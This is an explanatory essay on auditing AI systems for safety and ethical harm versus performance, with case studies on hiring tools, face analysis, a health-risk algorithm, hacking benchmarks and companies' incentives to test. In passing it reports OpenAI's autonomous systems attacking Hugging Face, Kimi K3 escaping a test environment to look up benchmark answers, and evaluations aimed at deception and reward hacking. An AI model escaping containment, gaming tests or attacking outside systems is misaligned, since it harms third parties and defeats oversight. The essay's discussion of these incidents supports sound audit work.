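# Auditing AI for Safety and Ethical Harms versus Auditing Its Performance

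## What an AI audit is and what it can examine

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that makes it, against a stated standard or claim. The auditor is independent of the people who built the system. The system may do one narrow task, such as ranking job applicants or flagging hospital patients for extra care, or it may be a general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Regulators use audits to check whether a system meets the law, and companies use them to find risks in their own products. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, points out that customers and other outsiders use audits to decide how to deal with a company.

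An auditor can examine how well an AI system performs its task or whom it may harm. The two questions need different evidence.

### Audits, evaluations and certificates

People use the word "audit" loosely, and Mökander warns that this makes a company's claim to have passed one hard to check. To see how an audit differs from related practices, suppose an employer buys software that scores résumés and sends the highest-scoring applicants to a recruiter.

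An evaluation is a test or measurement of a system's behaviour. For example, the vendor might run a thousand old résumés through the tool and record how often its scores match the decisions of experienced recruiters. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Several vendors could run their tools on the same public set of résumés to see which did best on that set, but the employer would learn little from the scores about how any of the tools will treat its own applicants.

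An audit uses evaluations as one of several sources of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, describes an audit as a process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to establish whether its statements are accurate and whether it meets the applicable standards. For the hiring tool, the standard might be employment law or the vendor's own promise that the tool ignores race. The auditor might test the tool, read the vendor's records of how it trained the software and interview the engineers, and would then have to judge whether the tool meets the standard.

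An impact assessment describes the effects a tool could have in the future. The employer's own staff might write one before buying the tool, setting out which applicants it could affect and how, and no outsider has to take part. A certificate is a formal statement that a product or company met a standard. An audit may lead to a certificate, which is then about as reliable as the audit. A certificate for an AI system can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, once the company has adjusted the model or the software around it.

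### Who does the auditing

In a first-party audit, the developer examines itself, ideally through staff who did not build the system. The first-party document outsiders most often see is the system card, which reports the developer's tests of a model at release but falls well short of an audit. Insiders can see more than anyone else, but they work for a company that wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

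A third party is an outside body that neither builds nor buys the system. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it invites third parties to test its systems because they can confirm its safety claims and protect it against blind spots.

Some third parties are commercial firms that the developer hires. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, plans to have the consultancy Accenture test its models and safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own interest in how safe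 people believe AI to be.

Nonprofits do this work too. METR, which specialises in evaluating the most capable models, got employee-like access of its own in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine, but such independence does not guarantee freedom to publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up.

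Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed, but doubt that governments could do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts. Regulators may also inspect companies to enforce the law. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, suggested that a regulator might want to know, for example, whether an online platform's algorithms amplify COVID-19 misinformation or recommend harmful material to children. It found little agreement at the time about what an inspection would involve.

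### What an auditor can examine

The narrowest thing an audit can examine is a model, the trained program by itself. A deployed system is the model plus everything around it, including the instructions a company gives it, the filters on its output and the people who act on what it produces. In the hiring case, the model produces scores, and the system also includes the cut-off the employer chose and the recruiter who may never open a résumé that scores below it. A badly chosen cut-off could be unjust to an applicant even if the model is fair.

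What an auditor can examine depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the system, for example by sending in résumés and reading the scores. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, above all its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. Some access falls in between. OpenAI let METR read the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the intermediate reasoning the model writes before it answers. A few months earlier, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of the leading models had only black-box access, and no more of it than an ordinary user, according to Brundage and colleagues.

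An audit can also examine the company and its processes, because testing the finished product won't reveal some faults. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, give the example of an attack on a model's training data, which may be imperceptible once training is over. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where nobody can judge safety from the end product alone, so inspectors follow the whole design process. Product testing can also miss ethical harms. A tool's résumé scores won't show whether the vendor took people's data without permission or mistreated the workers who labelled it.

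Another reason to look beyond the product is that problems can arise before it is finished. In 2026 autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is not neutral, since it is an evaluator that wants deeper access for itself, but the argument does not depend on who makes it.

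Auditors have begun to examine whole companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up research inside one company, which no test of a single model could establish. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Auditors can also examine a company's own tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which the research group's staff will check how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task instead of doing it).

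### From housing tests to frontier models

The familiar sense of "audit" comes from accounting. Mökander dates modern auditing from 1844, when the British Parliament began to require company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Social scientists also use the word for a field experiment that detects discrimination. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who devised it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing, but Mökander dates the earliest such studies to the 1950s. In one common version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this in a 2004 study and found that résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names.

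Researchers then applied the method to software. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney showed that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. Course slides from Penn HCI, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, place this result at the start of AI auditing.

A year later Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing online platforms in general. Their first example was SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines built with IBM. SABRE cut the time needed to book a ticket from as much as three hours to a few minutes, but it also tended to list American's own flights first, even when they were much longer and more expensive than others. Measuring booking speed would not have revealed this bias. The airline's president told Congress that the preferential display was the reason for having the system, and in 1984 the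 US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose how they ranked flights.

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs for such audits, ranging from reading a platform's code to paying ordinary people to run searches and save the results. They expected little from reading code, because no programmer openly writes illegal discrimination into it, and the harm may appear only when the code runs on a particular set of data. Many studies of outputs soon followed. One of the best known, by Buolamwini and Gebru in 2018, found that systems for classifying faces by gender were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

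Auditing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, grew out of developers' own safety checks. Manheim and colleagues mention the internal evaluations and staged release of OpenAI's GPT-2, the "model cards" researchers proposed in 2019, and the red teaming of GPT-4, in which testers deliberately tried to make the model behave harmfully. Brundage and colleagues judged that auditing in their strict sense, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist in December 2025, but they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

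After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. Safety researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the terms fell far short of the promise. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

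### Two questions about a hiring tool

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the employer with the résumé software, 500 from each of two groups. In each group, 100 people would do the job well. The tool passes 200 applicants to the recruiter. These figures are invented, but a real tool could easily produce a similar pattern.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would do the job well | 100 | 100 |
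| Passed to the recruiter | 130 | 70 |
| Good applicants among those passed | 90 | 50 |
| Good applicants rejected | 10 | 50 |

An auditor may ask whether the tool picks good employees. It does, since 140 of the 200 people it passes on (70%) would do well, compared with 20% of people picked at random. The rate is also about the same in both groups (69% and 71%), so the recruiter, who meets only the people the tool passes on, has no reason to suspect a problem.

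The auditor may instead ask whom the tool wrongly rejects. It turns away 10% of the good applicants in group A and 50% of those in group B. These 60 people never reach the recruiter, so neither the employer nor the auditor knows how they would have done. That is why the old résumé experiment is still useful. If two résumés differ only in the name and the tool scores them differently, qualifications cannot explain the gap. The employer also loses a good worker with each wrongful rejection, so performance and harm overlap here, but the 70% figure would be no worse if all 60 came from group B.

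Definitions of auditing leave open which question an auditor should pursue. Mökander counts technical performance among the things an audit may cover, alongside compliance with company policy and the law. Brundage and colleagues restrict their audits to safety and security, where unreliable performance matters if it could do serious harm. An auditor with enough time could look into everything, but Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, and METR's team inside Anthropic has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The dispute is over whether outside auditors should spend their limited time on how well a system works or on whom it harms.

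## How performance, safety and ethical harm overlap and differ

To choose between studying performance and studying harm, auditors must be able to tell them apart. Performance is how well a system does the task a company built or sold it to do. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of injury, misuse or loss of human control. An ethical harm is a wrong that a system, or the process of making it, does to people, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. In practice, one measurement often bears on several of these.

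### Two models and 10,000 applicants

Suppose an employer has to choose between two models for screening job applications. It tests both on 10,000 past applicants whose ability it already knows, 9,000 from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority, and counts how many people each model misjudges. In this invented case the results are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 9,000 majority applicants | 180 (2%) | 360 (4%) |
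| Errors among 1,000 minority applicants | 200 (20%) | 40 (4%) |
| All errors | 380 | 400 |
| Overall accuracy | 96.2% | 96.0% |

An auditor who cares only about performance will choose model A, which makes 20 fewer mistakes than model B. But an auditor looking for discrimination will notice that A misjudges minority applicants ten times as often as majority applicants, and may well choose B.

Switching from A to B misjudges 160 fewer minority applicants but 180 more majority applicants, so A does less harm if every mistake is equally bad. To choose B, the auditor has to believe that concentrating the mistakes on one group is wrong in itself, or that a mistake harms minority applicants more, perhaps because fewer other employers will hire them. The kind of mistake also matters. If most of A's 200 errors pass unqualified people on to an interview, they harm the employer rather than the minority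 applicants.

The performance ranking is fragile as well, because an overall accuracy score depends partly on who is in the test. If m is the minority's share of the applicants, A's overall error rate is 0.02 + 0.18m, which exceeds B's 0.04 once m is above one-ninth. With 1,200 minority applicants out of 10,000, A would make 416 errors and B would still make 400, so B would perform better overall too, even though neither model has changed.

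### Uneven accuracy in face analysis

The mix of people in a test turned out to matter a great deal for software that analyses faces. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two photograph collections that researchers used as benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of the other collection. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

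The two researchers therefore built their own test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017, they ran the photographs through three commercial products that label a face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

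| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 93.7% | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Error rate, darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Error rate, darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Error rate, lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Error rate, lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru point out that a company might have used the first row to argue that its product was ready for the market. Yet darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the photographs and accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes. European parliaments tended to publish sharper photographs, which could have explained the difference, so the researchers also looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product misjudged 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody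 else.

The older benchmarks would have hidden most of this. If the test had used the same mix of people as IJB-A, Microsoft's four error rates would have produced an overall accuracy of about 97.8%.

In this case performance and harm are almost the same thing. The product harms darker-skinned women by working worse for them, and the only way to find that is to measure accuracy for each group. An auditor who left accuracy to the company would have missed it. High overall accuracy didn't conflict with reducing that harm either. In the invented example the employer has to give up a little accuracy to even out the errors, but Microsoft's product had both the highest overall accuracy and the lowest error rate for darker-skinned women.

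Making the software equally accurate for everyone would not settle how it should be used. A wrong gender label may matter little, but Buolamwini and Gebru note that police use related software to identify suspects, and a confident mistake there could lead to a false accusation. More accurate software would lead to fewer false accusations, but it would also make surveillance more effective.

### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

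Breaking accuracy down by group doesn't always expose discrimination. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

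The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score every year. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

The software did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, for example, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs for each race would have found little to object to.

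Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, about 26% more than the average of 3.8 among white patients. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at equal scores. This corroboration is useful because a count of diagnoses depends on how often people see a doctor.

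This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, for reasons that may include worse access to care and distrust of doctors. Software that predicts spending accurately will therefore rate a Black patient as less needy than an equally sick white patient. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

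Optum, which made the software, called these conclusions misleading, arguing that health systems consider many things besides cost when they select patients (Morse, *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*). The hospital's records suggest that these other considerations reduced the disparity only a little. Doctors had the final say on enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. If patients with each score had been enrolled at random, at the same rate as the doctors enrolled them, the share would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness would have made it 29.2%.

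A performance audit could have missed this problem even if it had tested the software against its stated purpose, finding people with complex health needs, instead of against cost. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the same data, one for total cost, one for avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and one for chronic illness. All three did reasonably well at all three tasks. They differed most in predicting cost, where the top 3% of patients accounted for 16.5% of all spending when ranked by the cost predictor and 12.1% when ranked by the illness predictor. The Black share of that top group, however, ranged from 14.1% to 26.7% depending on the predictor. To see the harm, an auditor needed a sound measure of need, which any good performance test requires, and also a comparison by race, which a performance test could easily leave out.

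### One hacking score, two readings

Better performance at the real task would have helped the sick patients whom the software failed to identify. On some other tasks, however, a model that performs better can also do more damage.

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model available at first only through Moonshot's own services, and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. Once a model's weights are public, making it an "open-weight" model, anyone can download it and run it without the developer's supervision. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes an unusual section of the launch announcement, in which Moonshot said the model had kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks, so it removed both and kept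 the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. For comparison, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

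A company that wants to find the holes in its own software before criminals do would correctly read the missing 9.5 points as a loss of performance, while an auditor worried about misuse would correctly read them as an improvement. Government testers generally take the second view. In American and British results published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. The results also show that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

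The cut was modest, and the released model is still more than twice as successful as Kimi K3. Moonshot says in its defence that it didn't want to extend what freely available models can do. By its own figures, the cut from 90.5% to 81% kept the model from beating DeepSeek's. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. An auditor can't weigh these arguments from the score alone, because the danger depends on who will have the model, what safeguards surround it, and whether the developer could withdraw it. Moonshot can't withdraw the model once people have the weights.

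Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, describe the same reversal in general terms. GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at almost everything, and people may judge it less safe for that very reason, since it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. (Whether scores on safety tests simply rise and fall with general ability is a separate, statistical question.)

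### Trade-offs between safety, fairness, privacy and accuracy

Moonshot deliberately gave up some hacking ability, but developers can also lose qualities they meant to keep. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that improving one dimension of responsible AI, such as privacy, tends to make another worse.

Much of its evidence concerns differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training so that nobody can pick out one person's data. Kemmerzell and Schreiner applied it to image classifiers trained on four sets of faces. Privacy improved on all four, but fairness fell and accuracy dropped by as much as 33 percentage points. Wasif and colleagues studied institutions that train a shared model without pooling their records. Stronger privacy protection cut accuracy by 14.8 points in detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Hospitals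 with little data suffered most, and their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%.

In the same study, methods that protect privacy by encryption kept fairness steadier but needed two to three times as much computing power. Some of the apparent conflict between privacy and fairness therefore depends on how much the developer is willing to spend.

Stanford HAI summarises the research as showing that such techniques "consistently degraded" other dimensions, which slightly overstates its evidence. In Kemmerzell and Schreiner's experiments, training on more varied images made the classifiers more robust, more accurate and easier to explain, with only minor losses of privacy and fairness. The chapter also cautions that these studies cover specific tasks, not general-purpose systems.

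For language models, the best evidence comes from *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared 32 models that had an added defence against one risk with the same models before the defence, on nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy. In 77.1% of 166 comparisons, the defence significantly changed a risk it was not meant to affect, usually for the worse. In four of the cases where a risk got worse, the researchers also gave the original model a similar amount of harmless extra training. This did not reproduce the damage, so the defence itself was probably responsible. Some side effects appeared only when testers attacked the model to extract private data, not when they asked it direct questions.

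These side effects aren't inevitable. Meng and colleagues identified parts of the models that seemed to pull two risks in opposite directions, and held them fixed while adding the defence. In five cases this cancelled between 35% and 196% of the unwanted increase, and the defence still met its target. (A figure above 100% means that the second risk ended up lower than before the defence.)

*aiXamine* (2026) compares models with one another instead, and finds a correlation of −0.39 between safety and usefulness. Squaring this gives about 0.15, so differences in safety account for roughly 15% of the variation in usefulness. The link is modest, and comparing different companies' models can't show that making one of them safer would make it less useful. Privacy had almost no relationship with the other dimensions, so an auditor can infer very little about a model's privacy from a good safety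 score. This result is consistent with the finding that defences can damage privacy, because the many other differences between models can hide the effect of a change within one model.

A single measure in these tests can also reflect both safety and performance. One of the nine measures that Meng and colleagues used is how often a model refuses harmless requests. They count these refusals as a safety risk, but a paying customer would also see them as poor performance.

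### Which harms should count

If protecting people from one harm can expose them to another, auditors who are told to focus on harm still need to know which harms to prioritize. Among people who agree that audits should focus on harm, some put discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers first, while others put misuse and loss of human control first. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose for the leading AI companies fit the second view, since they cover only safety and security.

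The argument for starting with discrimination, privacy and labour is that these harms are happening now, to people who can't easily avoid them. The patients in the hospital study didn't choose the software that scored them, and many probably didn't know it existed. Researchers were able to measure what it did and show how to correct it. Other institutions are also less likely to do this work. Stanford HAI finds that institutions have grown fastest in safety, with government institutes now operating in several countries, while nobody has the standard data needed to track progress on fairness and privacy.

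Harm to workers is even easier to miss, since product tests can't detect it and companies disclose little about it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they make public, and their average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in 2025. Scores were lowest in the category covering what goes into building a model, including data and labour.

The case for starting with misuse and loss of control rests on how bad the worst outcomes could be. Safety engineers judge a risk by both its likelihood and its severity, as Yu and colleagues explain, so a rare event can matter more than a common one. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills a million people has the same expected death toll as 1,000 certain deaths a year. Some mistakes are also permanent. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas a hospital can replace a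 biased algorithm.

This side bases its argument partly on observed behavior. Kimi's success rate on Moonshot's hacking test rose from 33.3% to 81% from one version to the next. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online, and OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face in the same year.

Much of the disagreement is about that one-in-a-thousand figure. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster by counting past ones. People who put present harms first can fairly object that a guessed probability, multiplied by a very large harm, will outweigh any amount of documented injury. Their opponents can reply that reliable data would come only after the disaster, too late to prevent it.

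The available incident counts are too incomplete to settle the question. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. But according to Stanford HAI, the database favours conspicuous cases and English-language news. A biased risk score doesn't make the news until a researcher obtains the records, and the database can't include catastrophes that haven't happened.

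Existing tests don't help much with severity either. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Most of the benchmarks (170) use prepared prompts to check for dangers that researchers already understand. Both sides have grounds to criticise this coverage, because the benchmarks rarely address the particular harms that vulnerable groups face and only two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

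Which harms matter most in an audit depends partly on the system, so a single ranking for all audits makes little sense. For a tool that ranks job applicants, discrimination is the obvious danger and loss of control is hardly a concern. A frontier model that can break into computer networks and also advises people about jobs and medicine could cause both safety and ethical harms. An auditor of such a model can't safely examine one kind and ignore the other, because a defence against misuse may make the model more likely to leak personal data.

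### Who gains power from a system

Some critics think all such audits start too late, after someone has already decided what the system is for. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing*, give an example based on New York City's law on hiring software, which requires auditors to compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups. An employer who hires 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants selects both groups at the same rate and passes. The comparison leaves out why only two women applied. Galdon Clavell's firm, Eticas.ai, sells audits that also compare applicants with the surrounding population, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the arithmetic is sound. It is less clear what the low number of women proves. Women may have stayed away because of the employer's reputation, or there may be few women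 in the trade, and the auditor would have to find out which.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, go further and want auditors to ask who gains power from a system. Their test has four questions:

- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who gets the benefits and who bears the errors?
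- Who can challenge a decision and get it corrected?

Ragnedda and Ruiu's main example is the hospital software, which they describe as "competently predicting the wrong thing". Their first question would have required someone to explain why cost should stand for need. Their third question changes what performance means. If an agency saves money by automating its decisions, and applicants then spend weeks appealing against mistakes, Ragnedda and Ruiu would count those weeks as part of the system's performance.

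They expect the objection that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to legislatures and courts. They agree that auditors shouldn't make policy, but answer that a system's objective is already a policy choice, and that treating it as a technical detail only protects it from scrutiny. This is a good argument for making companies and public bodies disclose who chose the objective and why, but a weaker one for letting an auditor pass or fail a system based on what they disclose. An audit measures something against a standard, and there is no agreed standard for how much power a company may gain from its software. An auditor can check whether a rejected applicant can reach someone with authority to reverse the decision, but whether the overall balance of power is acceptable is a political question.

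Concerns about power can also conflict with concerns about safety. Once a model's weights are public, a hospital or a small business can run it on its own machines without depending on the developer's goodwill. An auditor asking about control would count that in the model's favour, while an auditor asking about misuse would consider it a risk.

### Where the distinction holds and where it fails

The distinction between performance and harm is most useful when what benefits the buyer harms someone else. Better hacking skills make Kimi more valuable to its users and more dangerous to anyone they might attack, and no improvement in its performance will remove that conflict. The distinction also applies to harms that never appear in the output. A model can do its job perfectly even if the people who labeled its training data were mistreated.

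Auditing for harm and auditing performance overlap when the harm consists of the system working badly, either for one group, as with the face-analysis products, or for everybody, as with systems that don't work at all. In these cases the harm audit is a performance test with a more careful breakdown of the results. The hospital software falls in between, because it did the task its makers had set very well but the task its patients needed much less well.

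Performance and harm are therefore better understood as two standards than as two kinds of evidence. An auditor focused on harm can reasonably ignore the 0.2-point gap in overall accuracy between the two hiring models, but still needs to know the error rates for each group and what the employer counted as an error.

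## The argument that companies already test performance but not harm

An outside auditor has to leave most of an AI system unexamined. One argument for spending the available time on harm starts from what the company will examine anyway. It has four premises:

1. Companies make money from performance, so they measure it without anyone telling them to.
2. Much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company, so the company has less reason to look for it.
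3. Auditors' time, skill and access are scarce.
4. An outside audit adds most where companies look least.

If these are all true, auditors should concentrate on harm and leave most performance testing to the companies.

The scarcity of auditors is hard to dispute. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could recruit enough experts to do most of the auditing. Companies plainly measure performance, because they compete on it, although some people doubt the figures they publish. The serious disagreements are about how little companies look for harm and whether auditors would be most useful in the areas companies neglect.

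### Who pays for a harm

Economists call a cost an "externality" when it falls on people other than those who decide to incur it, as when a factory saves money by polluting a river. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies the idea to AI, comparing many of its potential harms to pollution and tobacco.

Suppose a company can run a $1m safety test before releasing a product that might cause $100m of harm. The test would help the company find and fix a fault, cutting the chance of that harm by five percentage points. If the harm occurs, the company will bear 10% of it, through lost customers and legal costs, and other people will bear the rest.

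| | Everyone, including the company | The company alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm avoided | 5% of $100m = $5m | 10% of $5m = $0.5m |
| Cost of the test | $1m | $1m |
| Net gain | $4m | −$0.5m |

The harm test is worth more to society than it costs, but the company would lose money on it and so skips it. The same company would pay $1m for a performance test that prevented $5m in lost sales, because it would keep the whole $5m.

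More generally, a company gains from a safety test when *s* × *d* × *H* is greater than *C*. Here *H* is the size of the harm, *d* is how much the test reduces its probability, *C* is what the test costs, and *s* is the share of the harm that the company bears. In the example, the company would run the test if *s* were above 20%. Much of the disagreement over this argument is about the size of *s*, which varies greatly from one harm to another.

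According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. When someone uses AI to make a sexual image with another person's face, the person shown may never have been a customer of the company. The Black patients in the hospital study had no way of knowing that software had ranked them below equally sick white patients, so they were not in a position to complain to Optum.

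The managers who decide what to test may care even less about harm than their company's share of it would suggest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers of AI companies probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, and notes that many of these companies are startups spending their cash very quickly. A startup that might not exist in a few years has little reason to pay for a test that would prevent harm a decade from now.

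This is good economic reasoning, but nobody has measured *s* for AI companies. The 2025 safety report relied on theory and studies of other industries, and acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. Two relevant papers from late 2026, by Gan and by Tsoy, also rely on theoretical models.

### Racing rivals

Competition can make testing less worthwhile for the company. Suppose the $1m test also delays the product by two weeks, and the company loses $3m of profit to a rival. The test now costs the company $4m, so the company would have to bear 80% of the harm before testing paid off. The cost to society barely changes, because the rival gains what the company loses. If every company had to run the same test, most of the $3m loss would disappear.

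*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for the most advanced AI. In the model, three companies decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A company that gets ahead is more likely to win a large commercial prize. But faster progress leaves less time for safety research, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Each company considers only its own losses, so it ignores two-thirds of the damage to the industry and all the damage to everyone else.

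With Gan's numbers, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff. If going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, Gan attributes 65% of the resulting difference in the chance of catastrophe to the contest for the prize and the rest to the externality. If full speed carries a 25% chance, the contest accounts for 44% of the difference and the externality for the rest.

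These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore isn't evidence of whether real companies race this hard. It is more useful for showing that the externality alone would not make them do so. At the assumed speed, impatience and the externality together justify forgoing only about a tenth of the safety benefit of waiting another month. In the model, the fear of losing to a rival explains the rest.

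There is some direct evidence of companies overriding safety concerns. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. One would expect this in a race, although executives can also misjudge a warning for ordinary reasons. The case also complicates the argument for auditing harm, because people inside OpenAI had looked for the danger and found it. In a case like this, an outside auditor is useful mainly because the warning reaches someone the executives can't overrule.

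### What developers publish about harm

The most thorough evidence that developers neglect harm comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers the reports that developers published alongside 186 models, plus 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them independent studies and leaderboards. It scores the detail on each of seven social impacts from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 means a vague mention, 2 means a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 means enough detail for a reader to properly understand what the developer tested.

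Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while third-party reports averaged 2.64. The size of this gap is somewhat misleading because developers got a zero for any topic they published nothing about, such as privacy, while outside researchers were scored only on the topics they studied. Without those zeros, the developers' average rises to about 1.8, going by the study's published totals. Reuel and colleagues also accepted only peer-reviewed papers among the third-party studies, and reviewers usually insist on a description of the method. Developers still score lower, but the larger problem is how often they publish nothing.

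| Social impact | Developers' release reports that omit it | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

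(A study that tested ten models counts as ten results.)
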